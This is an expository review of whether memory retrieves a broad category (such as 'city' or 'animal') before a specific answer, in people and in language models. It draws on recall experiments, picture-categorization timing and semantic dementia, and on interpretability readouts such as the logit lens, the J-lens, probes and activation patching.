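# Coarse category retrieval before specific recall in language models and human memory

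## Recall in people and in language models: the background

Recall is often partial. People who answer a factual question wrongly tend to name another item of the right kind, and people who give no answer can often still say what kind of thing it is. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, show a pattern that looks similar. When researchers translate the intermediate steps of a model's computation into words, a word for the kind of answer ("city", "language") sometimes appears at an earlier step than the answer itself. Category information is knowledge of what kind of thing the answer is, such as a city or, more narrowly, a French city, without knowledge of the specific answer, such as "Lyon".

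Duñabeitia, Griffin and colleagues (2016), in *The Spanish General Knowledge Norms*, asked 294 people in Spain, most of them students, which country uses the yen. Of these, 134 answered Japan and 133 answered China. China is wrong, but it is also an East Asian country. Language models make similar errors. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, asked the model Qwen2.5-72B for the word for the belief that countries should run their foreign relations without consulting others. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, though it could pick "unilateralism" out of four options. Neither error shows that the category was retrieved before the specific answer. The yen question contains the word "country", so nobody had to retrieve that part.

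### Recall, recognition and cues

Psychologists test memory in several ways. In free recall, people produce what they remember without any hints. In cued recall, they get a cue that helps them remember, such as a definition, a category name or a first letter. In a recognition test, they pick the answer from a set of alternatives. Answering an ordinary factual question is a form of cued recall, with the question as the cue.

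People can often recognize an item they could not recall, so failing to recall it does not mean they have lost it. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, supplied the standard terms for this distinction. An item is available if it is stored in memory, and accessible if the person can produce it with the cues at hand.

Their experiment used 929 high-school students in Toronto. Each student heard one list of 12, 24 or 48 words, grouped into categories of one, two or four words. A tape recording gave each category's name before its words ("weapons: bomb, cannon"), and the students knew they had to remember only the words. Half then wrote down the words they remembered on blank numbered lines, while the other half had answer sheets with the category names printed on them. Both halves were treated identically until the test, so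 they must have stored the same number of words on average, and any difference in their scores had to come from retrieval.

Students given category names recalled more words on all nine lists, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the easiest, which had 12 words in three categories. The difference was largest for the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where students with category names recalled 19.8 more words, a gain of 126% (roughly 35 words against 16). When the students who had started with blank lines took a second test with the category names, they recalled words they had just failed to write down, though their totals always stayed slightly below the other group's.

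Cues might raise scores through guessing, since anyone who sees "weapons" might write "bomb" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this on the 24-word list with four words per category, which had the smallest significant gain from cues. Students with cues wrote an average of 3.1 more words than students without, counting wrong ones. Based on norms for how often people name each word when given its category, lucky guesses among those extra words should have added only about 0.16 correct words per student, but the actual gain was 1.7.

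The number of words a student recalls equals the number of categories from which the student recalls anything, multiplied by the average number of words recalled from each of those categories. Giving students the category names as cues raised only the number of categories, by helping them recall words from categories they would otherwise have missed altogether. On the lists with two or four words per category, students recalled an average of 2.32 words from each category they recalled anything from, with or without cues. Tulving and Pearlstone inferred two independent processes, one that gives access to a larger unit of memory and one that gives access to the items in it.

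That is good evidence that reaching a category and reaching an item within it can succeed or fail separately. It is weaker evidence about how people answer questions in general, because the experimenters had organized the lists by category and spoken each category's name aloud minutes before the test. The material itself therefore encouraged people to recall items through their categories.

Tulving and Pearlstone thought that comparing recall with recognition was only partly relevant to finding out what is available in memory, because a recognition test presents the whole item and asks for a decision about it, while recall requires producing it. Recognition can also fail for words that a person can recall. Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?* describes an experiment in which 16 people learned 48 word pairs until they had been through them twice without a mistake. When shown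 the second words of the pairs in a recognition test, they still missed about 10%. Seeing a word is itself a cue, and here it was less effective than seeing the word's partner.

Human retrieval also takes time, and the time varies. Nelson and Narens (1980), in *Norms of 300 General-Information Questions*, told students to search their memory a bit longer if an answer did not come at once, and timed 43 of them. For the capital of France, students who answered correctly took a median of 3.55 seconds to begin typing, including reading time, while those who got it wrong or gave up took a median of 14.38 seconds. Koriat (2000) points out that a person who cannot recall a name now may recall it later, and cites an experiment in which people took three consecutive recall tests on the same list and recalled only about half of the words on all three.

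### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. Each token of the input enters as a vector, a long list of numbers: 2,560 of them in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google. The vectors then pass through a fixed series of processing steps, the layers, of which that model has 34. A layer does not replace a vector with a new one. It reads the vector and adds something to it, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, the residual stream $h$ after layer $\ell$ is

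$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell .$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms each position on its own and often supplies stored facts.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma-3-4B-it gives "Austin" a probability of 92%. The software picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

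A language model's layers run in a fixed order, so it makes sense to ask whether "city" is present at layer 15 and "Austin" only at layer 25. But these steps all happen within one pass. Easy and hard questions go through the same 34 layers, and no layer can send its result back to an earlier one for another try. The closest a model can come to searching longer is to write more tokens, since each new token starts a new pass that can draw on the text so far. A person who thinks "it's a city, I'll have it in a moment" is in a state that lasts for seconds and may end in failure, and a middle layer is not obviously equivalent to that state. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026), a study of small models that name objects from descriptions, therefore compares models with people only on a pattern of outcomes (no name, but success on a related choice) and does not claim that they share a mechanism.

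### Reading the middle layers

A readout is a method that translates the vectors in the middle of a model into words or labels.

The simplest readout is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published in 2020. It applies the unembedding matrix to the vector from a middle layer as if that layer were the last. This produces a list of words ranked by how strongly the model would predict them if it stopped there. The method needs no training, but it assumes that middle layers encode words in the same way as the final layer. This is roughly true in later layers but often false in earlier ones, where an uninformative list may mean only that the encoding is different. A variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer by training it to match the model's final output. Because this training favors the final answer, the tuned lens is a poor tool for finding a category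 that precedes it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that it does tend to skip unspoken intermediate steps.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, using examples with known labels. To look for category information, they might collect activations from questions about cities and questions about languages, and train the probe to tell them apart. Unlike a lens, a probe can look for a category that has no single word, such as "French city". But a flexible enough probe can learn almost any labelling, so it may learn the categories itself rather than detect them in the model. Careful studies therefore also train the probe on randomly assigned labels and report how much better it does on the real ones.

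The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from Gurnee and colleagues. Suppose someone nudges the vector at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ very slightly. The final-layer vectors at that position and at every later position $t'$ will shift a little in response. For small nudges the shift is proportional to the nudge, and the table of numbers that converts one into the other is a Jacobian matrix. Gurnee and colleagues computed it for many positions in a thousand texts and took the average:

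$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{texts},\; t \le t'}{\mathrm{average}} \;\; \frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector that gets the nudge, and $z_{t'}$ is the final-layer vector at position $t'$.

To read a vector, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's usual last steps, which rescale the vector ("norm") and score the vocabulary:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

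The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity. A Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with how that text uses the concept. Averaging over many texts is meant to isolate the general tendency.

*Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the J-lens to compare how models register danger, describes the lens's readout as content the model could put into words later, and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives it mathematically as an average over anticipated outputs. The readout is therefore not a prediction of the next token, and category words in it need careful interpretation. If "city" ranks high, the model may be using the category as a step towards the answer, or it may just be in a state after which the word "city" tends to appear somewhere in the following text, as it often does near the name of a city.

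The lenses agree in the last layers but differ earlier. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that, for a question about the Mona Lisa, the J-lens showed competing painters at 16% of the model's depth, while the logit lens showed nothing related. From 64% onward, the two were nearly indistinguishable. A statement such as "the category is readable from layer 12" therefore means little without the name of the readout method. In its basic form, the J-lens covers only single-token concepts, and its output was mostly noise in roughly the first third of the Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues studied.

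They also use the lens to define the J-space, a part of the model's activity. Each word in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction, and usually no more than about 25 of these are strongly active at once. The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by adding together a small number of these directions in positive amounts. The J-space part of a typical activation accounts for less than 10% of its variance, so most of what a model computes lies outside the J-space.

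### Readable and used

These readouts show that a vector contains certain information, or something correlated with it, but not that the model uses that information to produce the answer. The information may be left over from earlier processing and ignored by later layers. A probe for "city" may have learned to detect the wording of questions about cities. Readouts can also contradict each other on the same vectors. In the three small models Cárdenas Piepereit tested, a similarity measure found information about an object's name, while a method that has the model describe the vector in words stayed close to chance.

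To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers change an activation in the middle of a pass, let the remaining layers run and see whether the output changes. They can add a word's direction to the vector (steering), remove it (ablation), exchange one word's direction for another's (a swap), or paste in the whole vector from a different text (activation patching). In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) could read "Texas" in the residual stream at the token "Dallas", although the Dallas question never mentions the state. When they swapped "Texas" for "California" there, at layer 21, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, with a probability of 89%. The usual control is a random change of the same size, because a large enough change to a vector can alter almost any answer.

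Across a few hundred such questions, Zahedi and colleagues could read the state or country both at the city's name and at the position where the answer was due, but the model used it only at the city's name. When they tried to change the answer to "what is the opposite of this word?", swapping J-lens directions almost never worked, but pasting in the other word's whole vector worked 80% of the time, so the vector held the word in a form that the later layers could use but the lens could not read. In these tests and a similar one on translation, words with many meanings were harder to read. For example, "flat" (24 senses in the dictionary they used) was harder to read than "decorative" (one), probably because averaging over contexts blurs a word that does different things in each.

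An intervention that doesn't change the model's answer is harder to interpret. If researchers remove the direction for "city" and the model still answers "Lyon", the model may not use the category to recall the answer, or it may have a second copy of the category elsewhere.

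## Three things "category first" can mean

"Category first" can mean three things. Order means that category information appears before the specific answer. Dependence means that the person or model uses the category to find the specific answer. Survival means that category information remains when the person or model fails to recall the specific answer. Each claim can be true without the others.

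### How the claims come apart

Suppose a language model is given the prompt "The capital of France is". The word "capital" leads it to represent "city" at layer 10, and at layer 20 it retrieves "Paris" from the word "France" alone. The category came first, but removing it would not change the answer. Later layers may also overwrite "city", so a category that comes first may no longer be represented when the model answers.

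A model's answer can depend on the category even if the model doesn't retrieve the category first. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, completes sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention term) directly raises the score of each possible answer. Some heads draw mainly on the words that specify what is wanted, "is in the country of", and raise the scores of many countries by amounts that hardly depend on the landmark. Others draw mainly on the name of the landmark or person and raise the scores of related facts, even irrelevant ones. For example, "basketball" still gets a boost after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". These contributions are added together, and the right answer tends to score highest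 because it gets both kinds. The category therefore affects the answer, but since the order of addition doesn't change the sum, the category's contribution could come last and still be decisive.

This is a weak kind of dependence, in which the category helps to choose among candidates that the model has found by another route. In the strong kind, the category changes what a later step retrieves. The filing cabinet is an example of the strong kind, but the heads in Pythia-2.8b are evidence only for the weak kind. Dependence could also run the other way, with the category following from the more specific answer. *The Time-Course of Ultrarapid Categorization* describes an older belief, based on picture-naming experiments, that people can label something an animal only once they know that it is, say, a dog.

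Tulving and Pearlstone's word lists suggest how recalling a word could depend on reaching its category, even if the category doesn't survive when the word is lost. Reaching the category apparently mattered, because category names helped students by bringing back categories they had missed altogether. But a student who missed "bomb" along with the rest of its category had probably failed to recall "weapons" too.

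Survival without order or dependence is plausible in semantic dementia, a rare disease that gradually destroys knowledge of meanings. According to *The meaning of 'life' and other abstract words*, patients first lose fine distinctions between closely related things and only later fail to identify things at a general level. In *The Role of Feature Sharedness in the Hierarchical Organization of Semantic Knowledge*, Marques (2013) proposes that damage is less likely to wipe out the features of a general category because more things share them. This explanation requires neither order nor dependence. A patient who has forgotten what distinguishes a zebra from a horse may still know what animals have in common, regardless of which kind of knowledge a healthy person retrieves first.

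### What evidence each claim needs

To show that a model retrieves the category before the specific answer, researchers need methods that detect both equally well. A readout that shows "city" but not "Lyon" at layer 12 is evidence of this order only if it would have shown "Lyon" had the information been there. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested six models on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite. In 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, adding a vector to the model's activations made it produce correct answers, even though the logit lens ranked the right answer in its top ten at most a tenth of the time at any layer. A more flexible probe could find the answers in five of those ten cases, so in those five the logit lens had missed information that was in the model.

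Testing for dependence requires an intervention that changes only the category. If a model uses "French city" to find "Lyon", replacing it with "Japanese city" should make the model name a Japanese city, not just make an error. Changing only the category is difficult, and as Sion (2026) notes in *Before the Choice* about such experiments in general, the causal conclusion is only as good as the selectivity of the intervention. If researchers obtain a direction for "French city" by averaging over Paris, Lyon and Marseille, it will contain some information about each city, so removing it may directly damage the specific answers. With people, researchers can instead give or withhold the category as a cue.

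To test whether knowledge of the category survives when specific recall fails, researchers need to ask for the category after such a failure and compare the results with those of people who never knew the answer. Many people who never learned the capital of Burkina Faso can say that it is an African city, without any memory of the answer having survived.

The same problem affects tests of the specific answer. Xia and colleagues measured it in their recognition test by replacing the right word with a wrong one that fitted the definition well. Models picked this decoy in 28% to 41% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four options. When the right word was restored, they picked it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had picked the decoy. At most that difference can be attributed to knowledge of the particular word.

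The wrong options also determine what a test can detect. Cárdenas Piepereit had models match an object's name to one of four descriptions: its own, that of a similar object, and those of two objects from other domains. A model that knew only the domain could rule out two descriptions but would have to guess between the others.

### When the question supplies the category

The question "What is the capital of France?" implies that the answer is a city. If "city" shows up in a middle layer, the model may have derived it from the question without retrieving anything about France.

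The wording of a question usually reveals a lot about the type of answer it calls for. In *Learning Question Classifiers*, Li and Roth trained a program to predict the answer's type from the question alone. After training on 5,500 questions, it gave the right type for 91.0% of 500 new ones when there were six types (such as "human" and "location") and for 84.2% when there were 50 (such as "city" and "mountain"). A later classifier, described in *Multi-class Hierarchical Question Classification for Multiple Choice Science Exams* (2019), reached 96.2% with six types and 92.0% with 50. A probe that predicts the answer's type from a model's activations with 90% accuracy may therefore be detecting only information that is already in the question's wording.

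Some questions leave the type of answer open. Li and Roth's example is "What do bats eat?", where the answer could be a food, a plant or an animal. A cleaner test would use the same wording for questions whose answers differ in type. The answer to "What gave polonium its name?" is a country, while the answer to "What gave curium its name?" is two people, Marie and Pierre Curie. Both questions are about chemical elements, and neither indicates the type of answer. To represent "country" for one and "person" for the other, a model has to use something about the element itself, even if only a hint in its spelling.

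Sion proves that a decoder cannot exceed 50% accuracy over many such pairs if it uses only what the two questions in each pair have in common. It must give the same guess for both questions, and since the right answers differ, that guess can be right for at most one of them. A probe that does better must be using something other than the shared wording.

A question can also contain only part of a category. "In which city did the Lumière brothers grow up?" contains "city" but not "French", so if a model represents "French city" before "Lyon", the "French" part has to come from stored information about the brothers. "What is the capital of France?" supplies both parts. An early representation of "city" can still help determine the model's answer there, as in Pythia-2.8b. Having the category in the question is therefore more of a problem for claims about retrieval than for claims about dependence.

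### One growing signal can look like two stages

Category information can also seem to come first when there is only a single process. Imagine a model that has to choose among three French cities (Paris, Lyon and Marseille) and three Japanese ones. As processing goes on, measured by $t$, the score of Paris grows as $3t$ and the scores of Lyon and Marseille as $2t$, while the Japanese cities stay at 0. Each French city gets $2t$ for being French, and Paris gets a further $t$ for being Paris. Both components start at the same moment and grow steadily. Softmax then gives the probabilities:

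$$P(\text{Paris}) = \frac{e^{3t}}{e^{3t}+2e^{2t}+3}, \qquad P(\text{a French city}) = \frac{e^{3t}+2e^{2t}}{e^{3t}+2e^{2t}+3}.$$

The 3 in each denominator stands for the three Japanese cities, which contribute $e^0 = 1$ each.

| $t$ | A French city | Paris | Paris, given that the city is French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 35% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 55% |
| 2.0 | 99% | 78% | 79% |
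| 2.9 | over 99% | 90% | 90% |

The model never takes a separate step for the country, but "a French city" passes 90% at about $t = 0.9$ and "Paris" only at about $t = 2.9$. Using 90% as the threshold for a settled answer would therefore make it look as if the model identified the country first and then searched for the city.

This gap appears even without a larger component for being French. If both components grow as $t$, so that Paris has $2t$ and the other French cities $t$, the probability of "a French city" passes 90% at about $t = 1.5$ and the probability of "Paris" at about $t = 3.0$. The first probability includes the second, so "Paris" can never pass a threshold before "a French city" does. Any measure that adds up the probabilities of a category's members therefore favors the category by construction. In a lens readout, the word "city" has its own score, so this order is not guaranteed.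 But if two signals start at the same time, the stronger one still passes a fixed threshold sooner.

The last column of the table offers a better test. It shows how strongly the model favors Paris over the other French cities, and it starts to rise from 33% immediately. If the model finished selecting the country before it started selecting the city, this number would stay at 33% until the country was selected. *The timing of visual object categorization* (Mack and Palmeri, 2011) draws the same contrast for people recognizing objects in pictures: "Fast simply means fast, it does not mean first." The order depends on when each kind of information first rises above chance, not when it becomes strong. That moment is hard to measure because a weak early preference for Paris is hard to distinguish from noise.

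### Fewer classes are easier to tell apart

A probe for the category usually has fewer labels to choose from than a probe for the specific answer. Guessing is right 50% of the time with two equally common countries and 2% of the time with 50 equally common cities. This baseline depends on the set of labels. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes with shuffled labels, which had nothing real to learn, scored about 50% on one task, 24% on another and 18% on a third.

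Coarse labels have two advantages besides being easier to guess. Errors within a class don't count, so a probe that confuses Lyon with Marseille still gets "French" right. Each label also has more training examples, which probably explains why, in Li and Roth's experiment, the gap between 6 and 50 types was 12.8 percentage points after training on 1,000 questions but only 6.8 after training on 5,500.

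A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random labels. Measuring it exposes probes that do well for the wrong reason. Nadaf's probes for predicting an object's color put the right color in their top ten more than 82% of the time, but the control showed that they were relying on how often each color occurred among the answers. Selectivity does not make a two-way choice comparable with a 50-way choice. An accuracy of 95% against a baseline of 50% and one of 47% against a baseline of 2% both give a difference of 45 points, but there is no reason to assume that the two differences are equivalent.

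A fairer comparison gives both probes the same number of options and training examples, such as French or Japanese for the category and Lyon or Marseille for the specific answer. Researchers can also sort the cities into two arbitrary groups, such as Paris, Osaka and Lyon against Tokyo, Marseille and Kyoto. If a probe can identify the arbitrary group as early as the country, then the country can be identified early because there are only two labels. The difficulty of the alternatives also matters. In an experiment Mack and Palmeri describe, people decided faster that a picture showed a dog when the other pictures showed buses than when they showed cats, though "dog" was equally specific both times.

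### Topic, part of speech and first letter

Coarse information about an answer can concern the topic of the question rather than the category of the answer. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", Chughtai and colleagues list "Paris", "iron" and "Gustave", which are connected with the topic, the tower, and "Pakistan", "China" and "Sudan", which are countries like the answer. Only "France" belongs to both groups. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a similar division among attention heads. In J-lens readings, one head contributed "Swedish" and "Sweden", the topic of the query, while two heads in the next layer contributed words of the same family as the answer.

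Part of speech and grammatical form can also narrow down an answer. In a past-tense task, another head in the same study contributed "prayed", "laughed" and "drank", which have the right form but come from the wrong verbs. Knowing a word's first letter narrows down the answer too, but this is only partial knowledge of the word's form and doesn't identify its category, since Lyon, Latin and lemon all begin with L.

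Researchers can separate topic from category by comparing the answers to four questions: the capitals of France and Japan, and the main language of each. A category signal should group Paris with Tokyo and French with Japanese, while a topic signal should group Paris with French and Tokyo with Japanese. All four answers are nouns, so part of speech cannot explain either grouping. With enough countries, researchers can also balance the answers' first letters.

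## Do people retrieve the category before the specific item?

In *Retrieval Time from Semantic Memory* (1969), Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that people store general knowledge as a tree, with "canary" below "bird" and "bird" below "animal". Each fact belongs at the highest point where it generally holds, so "can sing" sits at "canary", "can fly" at "bird" and "has skin" at "animal". To check that a canary has skin, a person has to climb two levels from "canary", and each level should take extra time.

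Collins and Quillian timed how long people took to judge sentences true or false by pressing a button. People took longer when the information was more general. They needed about 1.17 seconds to confirm that a canary is a bird and about 1.24 seconds to confirm that it is an animal. Confirming that a canary can sing took about 1.31 seconds, that it can fly 1.38, and that it has skin 1.47.

That is the opposite of retrieving the category first, but the task did not test recall. The sentence names the canary, so the person starts with the specific item and only has to find out what is true of it. Someone who has to come up with "canary" from a description might well retrieve "bird" first.

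The times people take to verify category statements do not fit a strict category tree. Rips, Shoben and Smith, in *Semantic Distance and the Verification of Semantic Relations* (1973), found that people confirm faster that a robin is a bird than that a goose is, though both sit one level below "bird". People also agreed faster that a dog is an animal than that a dog is a mammal, though "mammal" should lie between "dog" and "animal". Counting levels therefore does not predict how long people take, and how typical an item is of the category matters too.

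### Recognizing pictures

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, argued that what they called the basic level of description is special. It is the most general level at which members of a category still share many features and look alike. "Chair" is at the basic level, "furniture" is above it and "kitchen chair" is below it.

In one experiment by Rosch and colleagues, 45 students heard a name, saw a color photograph half a second later, and pressed one key if the name fitted and another if it did not. A third of the students heard only general names, a third only basic-level names and a third only specific names. When the name fitted, they took an average of 535 milliseconds to respond to basic-level names, 591 to general names and 659 to specific names. Rosch and colleagues speculated that people first recognize a chair as a chair and then infer from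 that that it is furniture.

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. Students decided whether two photographs were identical, sometimes after hearing a category name for what they would see. A basic-level name such as "chair" cut their time for identical pairs from 601 to 554 milliseconds. A general name such as "furniture" did not help (620 milliseconds with it and 592 without, not a significant difference). If people had to identify the general category before anything more specific, hearing it in advance should have made them faster.

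Much faster tasks give a different order. In *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009) flashed photographs of natural scenes for 26 milliseconds. Participants lifted a finger from a pad as fast as they could if the scene contained a target. In some blocks the target was any animal, and in others only a bird or only a dog. One group of 18 people took 394 milliseconds to respond to animals and 434 to birds. Another group of 18 took 386 milliseconds for animals and 452 for dogs.

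Half of the scenes without a target showed other animals, and these caused 90% of the false alarms in the bird task and 95% in the dog task. People almost never lifted their finger for a scene with no animal in it, so they apparently knew that they had seen an animal before they knew whether it was the target.

Macé and colleagues then varied the scenes that 14 people had to ignore while looking for dogs:

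| Task | Other scenes | Average response | Earliest reliable responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find animals | no animals | 395 ms | 309 ms |
| Find dogs | no animals | 391 ms | 306 ms |
| Find dogs | half show other animals | 459 ms | 348 ms |
| Find dogs | all show other animals | 478 ms | 367 ms |

People were slower to detect dogs only when they had to tell them from other animals. The last column is the most relevant to the order of retrieval. It gives the first moment, averaged over participants, at which correct responses clearly outnumbered false alarms, so it measures when information becomes usable rather than when it becomes strong. Information that separates dogs from other animals became usable about 40 to 60 milliseconds later than information that separates animals from everything else. This is good evidence that the broader category comes first, although a weak early signal for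 "dog" could have gone undetected.

It also changes how to interpret the results of Rosch and colleagues. Their false names always came from a different general category, so a student might see a chair after hearing "apple" but never after hearing "table". Coarse information was therefore enough to reject a wrong name at every level. Students still responded 56 milliseconds faster to "chair" than to "furniture", but this difference may have more to do with the words, and probably did not arise because finer information about the object arrived sooner. Macé and colleagues suggest that people retrieve common words such as "dog" faster than "animal". They note that macaque monkeys, which have no words, can do the animal task with about 90% accuracy and respond about 150 milliseconds faster than humans.

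### How "animal" can start first and "bird" finish first

In *Object categorization*, Rogers and Patterson (2007) reconcile the two results with a theory from Timothy Rogers and James McClelland's book *Semantic Cognition* (2004). In this theory, a concept such as "canary" or "bird" is a pattern of activity across many units (real or simulated neurons) rather than a single place in memory. Similar things have similar patterns.

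We can think of each pattern as a point in a space. Canaries and robins are close together, dogs are further away, and chairs are further still. The name "canary" applies to a small region, "bird" to a larger region around it, and "animal" to a much larger one around that. When someone sees a canary, their pattern of activity takes time to settle at the right point. On the way, it enters the animal region before the bird region, so the name "animal" starts to activate first.

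"Bird" then catches up because of how people learn names. A child who learns to call a canary a bird can apply the lesson to robins, which have similar patterns and the same name. Learning "canary" causes interference, because robins have similar patterns but a different name. Learning "animal" causes little confusion, but the lesson carries over poorly to dogs and fish, whose patterns are very different. So "bird" has the most consistent link between pattern and name, and it becomes active fastest once the pattern is close enough.

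Some invented numbers show how this can reverse the order. Suppose that $t$ milliseconds after a picture appears, the activity of the two names is

$$A_{\text{animal}} = \frac{t-100}{10}, \qquad A_{\text{bird}} = \frac{t-150}{5},$$

with each name at zero until its formula becomes positive. "Animal" starts at 100 milliseconds and "bird" at 150, but "bird" rises twice as fast and draws level at 200. If a person needs an activity of 20 to respond, "bird" gets there at 250 milliseconds and "animal" only at 300. Someone forced to answer at 180 milliseconds would do better with "animal", which has reached 8 while "bird" has reached 6.

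The theory therefore predicts that people who usually do better with "bird" will do better with "animal" if they have to answer sooner. An undated poster by Rogers, Watling and colleagues, *A basic-level disadvantage for speeded category-verification*, describes a test of this prediction. Participants read a name, heard four evenly spaced beeps and had to respond exactly on the last one, judging whether a picture matched the name. The time between the picture and the last beep was either the participant's own usual time for basic-level names or 250 or 400 milliseconds less. As the time got shorter, the advantage of basic-level names disappeared, and with the least time people were reliably more accurate with general names. Rogers and Patterson also report this reversal in healthy people.

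This supports the claim that the category comes before the specific item, but not that retrieving the item depends on retrieving the category. In the theory, "animal" does not help the person find "bird". Both names depend on the same pattern as it settles, and the pattern enters the animal region first because the bird region lies inside it. The order arises for the same reason as in the six-city example, where the probability of "a French city" had to pass any threshold before the probability of "Paris" did.

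The reversal is also better established than its explanation. Close and Pothos (2012), in *Object Categorization*, show that a much simpler model without neurons can account for the reversal. The model measures how much dividing a set of items into groups shortens a description of their similarities, given that items within a group should be more alike than items in different groups. It predicts both the usual advantage of the basic level and its reversal under time pressure. Close and Pothos do not think this refutes the network theory, since their model describes which groupings suit the data best and the network describes a process that might produce them. But the behavior alone does not establish that process.

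Rogers and McClelland's simulated networks also learn to separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish, because many features differ together between plants and animals and all push the network in the same direction. Evidence that children learn in this order is mixed. According to Macé and colleagues, Mandler and colleagues found that children of 18 to 30 months had broad categories of animals and vehicles but did not clearly separate the kinds within them. But Rosch and colleagues found that 3-year-olds were better at matching things of the same specific kind. When asked which two of three pictures showed the same kind of thing, the children were right 99% of the time if the match was between two cats, for example, but only 55% of the time if it was between two different kinds of animal.

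The children's success on the easier problems does not prove that they knew basic-level categories better. The third picture always came from the other domain, such as a car next to two cats, so they could have succeeded by telling animals from vehicles or just noticing that cats look alike. Their failures on the harder problems are more difficult to reconcile with the theory, because telling animals from vehicles would have been enough there too. Perhaps a young child can have a broad category without using it to decide what counts as "the same kind".

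### What semantic dementia leaves behind

People with semantic dementia lose fine distinctions before general ones. Elizabeth Warrington described this pattern in *The Selective Impairment of Semantic Memory* (1975). Her patients could often still tell that a picture showed an animal when they could no longer answer more specific questions about it. In *Contrasting patterns of comprehension for superordinate, basic-level, and subordinate names* (2008), Crutch and Warrington call this relative sparing of general knowledge well established.

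Hodges, Graham and Patterson (1995), in *Charting the progression in semantic dementia*, followed one patient, JL, for two years. At the start, his scores for listing animals and household items were at the bottom of the normal range, but he could name almost no breeds of dog or musical instruments. He could still sort pictures into living things and man-made objects long after he had become much worse at finer distinctions, such as whether an animal was large, foreign or fierce.

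JL also tried to name the same 260 pictures on four occasions. At first, even when he used a name from the wrong category, he never confused living things with man-made objects. By the fourth session, almost half of his wrong-category errors confused the two. His general knowledge lasted longer than his specific knowledge, but it also declined.

At one stage, however, he called every land animal "cat", "dog" or "horse", which are all basic-level names, so his vocabulary had not simply shrunk to general words. His surviving knowledge was partly of the broad category and partly of its most typical members. A patient who calls a zebra a horse still knows that it is a four-legged animal, even though he never says so.

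In the poster by Rogers and colleagues, nine patients judged, without time pressure, whether names at different levels of generality matched pictures. The two mildest cases still did best with basic-level names, as healthy people do. The six most severe cases were reliably worse with basic-level names than with general ones, and the group showed no impairment on general names.

Rogers and Patterson use such results to argue against an idea that Rosch and colleagues had speculated about, that people infer a general category such as animal from a basic-level one such as bird. If a patient can still tell that a robin is an animal but not that it is a bird, this inference cannot be the only way to reach the general category.

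It does not follow that healthy people retrieve "animal" first. In the network theory, brain damage distorts patterns of activity. A slightly distorted canary pattern may resemble the patterns for robins, so "canary" is wrong but "bird" is still right. If the distortion is severe, the pattern may resemble those for dogs, and only "animal" still fits. Like Marques's explanation, this one does not require healthy people to retrieve information in any particular order.

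JL's case is strong evidence that category knowledge can survive the loss of specific knowledge, because he was losing the names of common animals that an adult would be expected to have known, and tests over two years recorded much of the loss. But JL's knowledge was damaged, whereas a healthy person who takes ten seconds to remember a name had it in memory all along, so the distorted patterns the theory describes may not apply.

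### Recalling who someone is

Faces offer a more direct test of recall, because a face does not show the person's name or occupation. For *The Faces That Launched a Thousand Slips*, Young, Hay and Ellis (1985) had people keep diaries of their failures to recognize others. Burton, Jenkins and Robertson (2019) summarize the results in *I recognise your name but I can't remember your face*. In some of the more than 900 errors, people knew only that a face was familiar, and in others they knew a great deal about the person but not the name. No one recalled the name and nothing else about the person.

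Vicki Bruce and Andy Young built this into a model in *Understanding Face Recognition* (1986). In the model, people first recognize a face as familiar, then retrieve facts about the person, and only then retrieve the name. The process can stop at any point, which would explain why people in the diaries sometimes retrieved facts without a name but never a name without any facts. In laboratory experiments, people are usually faster to retrieve a famous person's occupation or nationality than the name. Even when the word is the same, people find it easier to remember that a stranger is a baker than that he is called Baker.

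The lack of diary entries in which someone recalled a name but no facts about the person is impressive, but it does not prove a fixed sequence. There are many facts to recall about a person and only one name, so even if facts and names came back independently, people would rarely recall the name and no fact at all. Brennen and colleagues reported at least one case of brain disease in which naming did occur without such knowledge, in *Naming Faces and Objects Without Comprehension* (1996).

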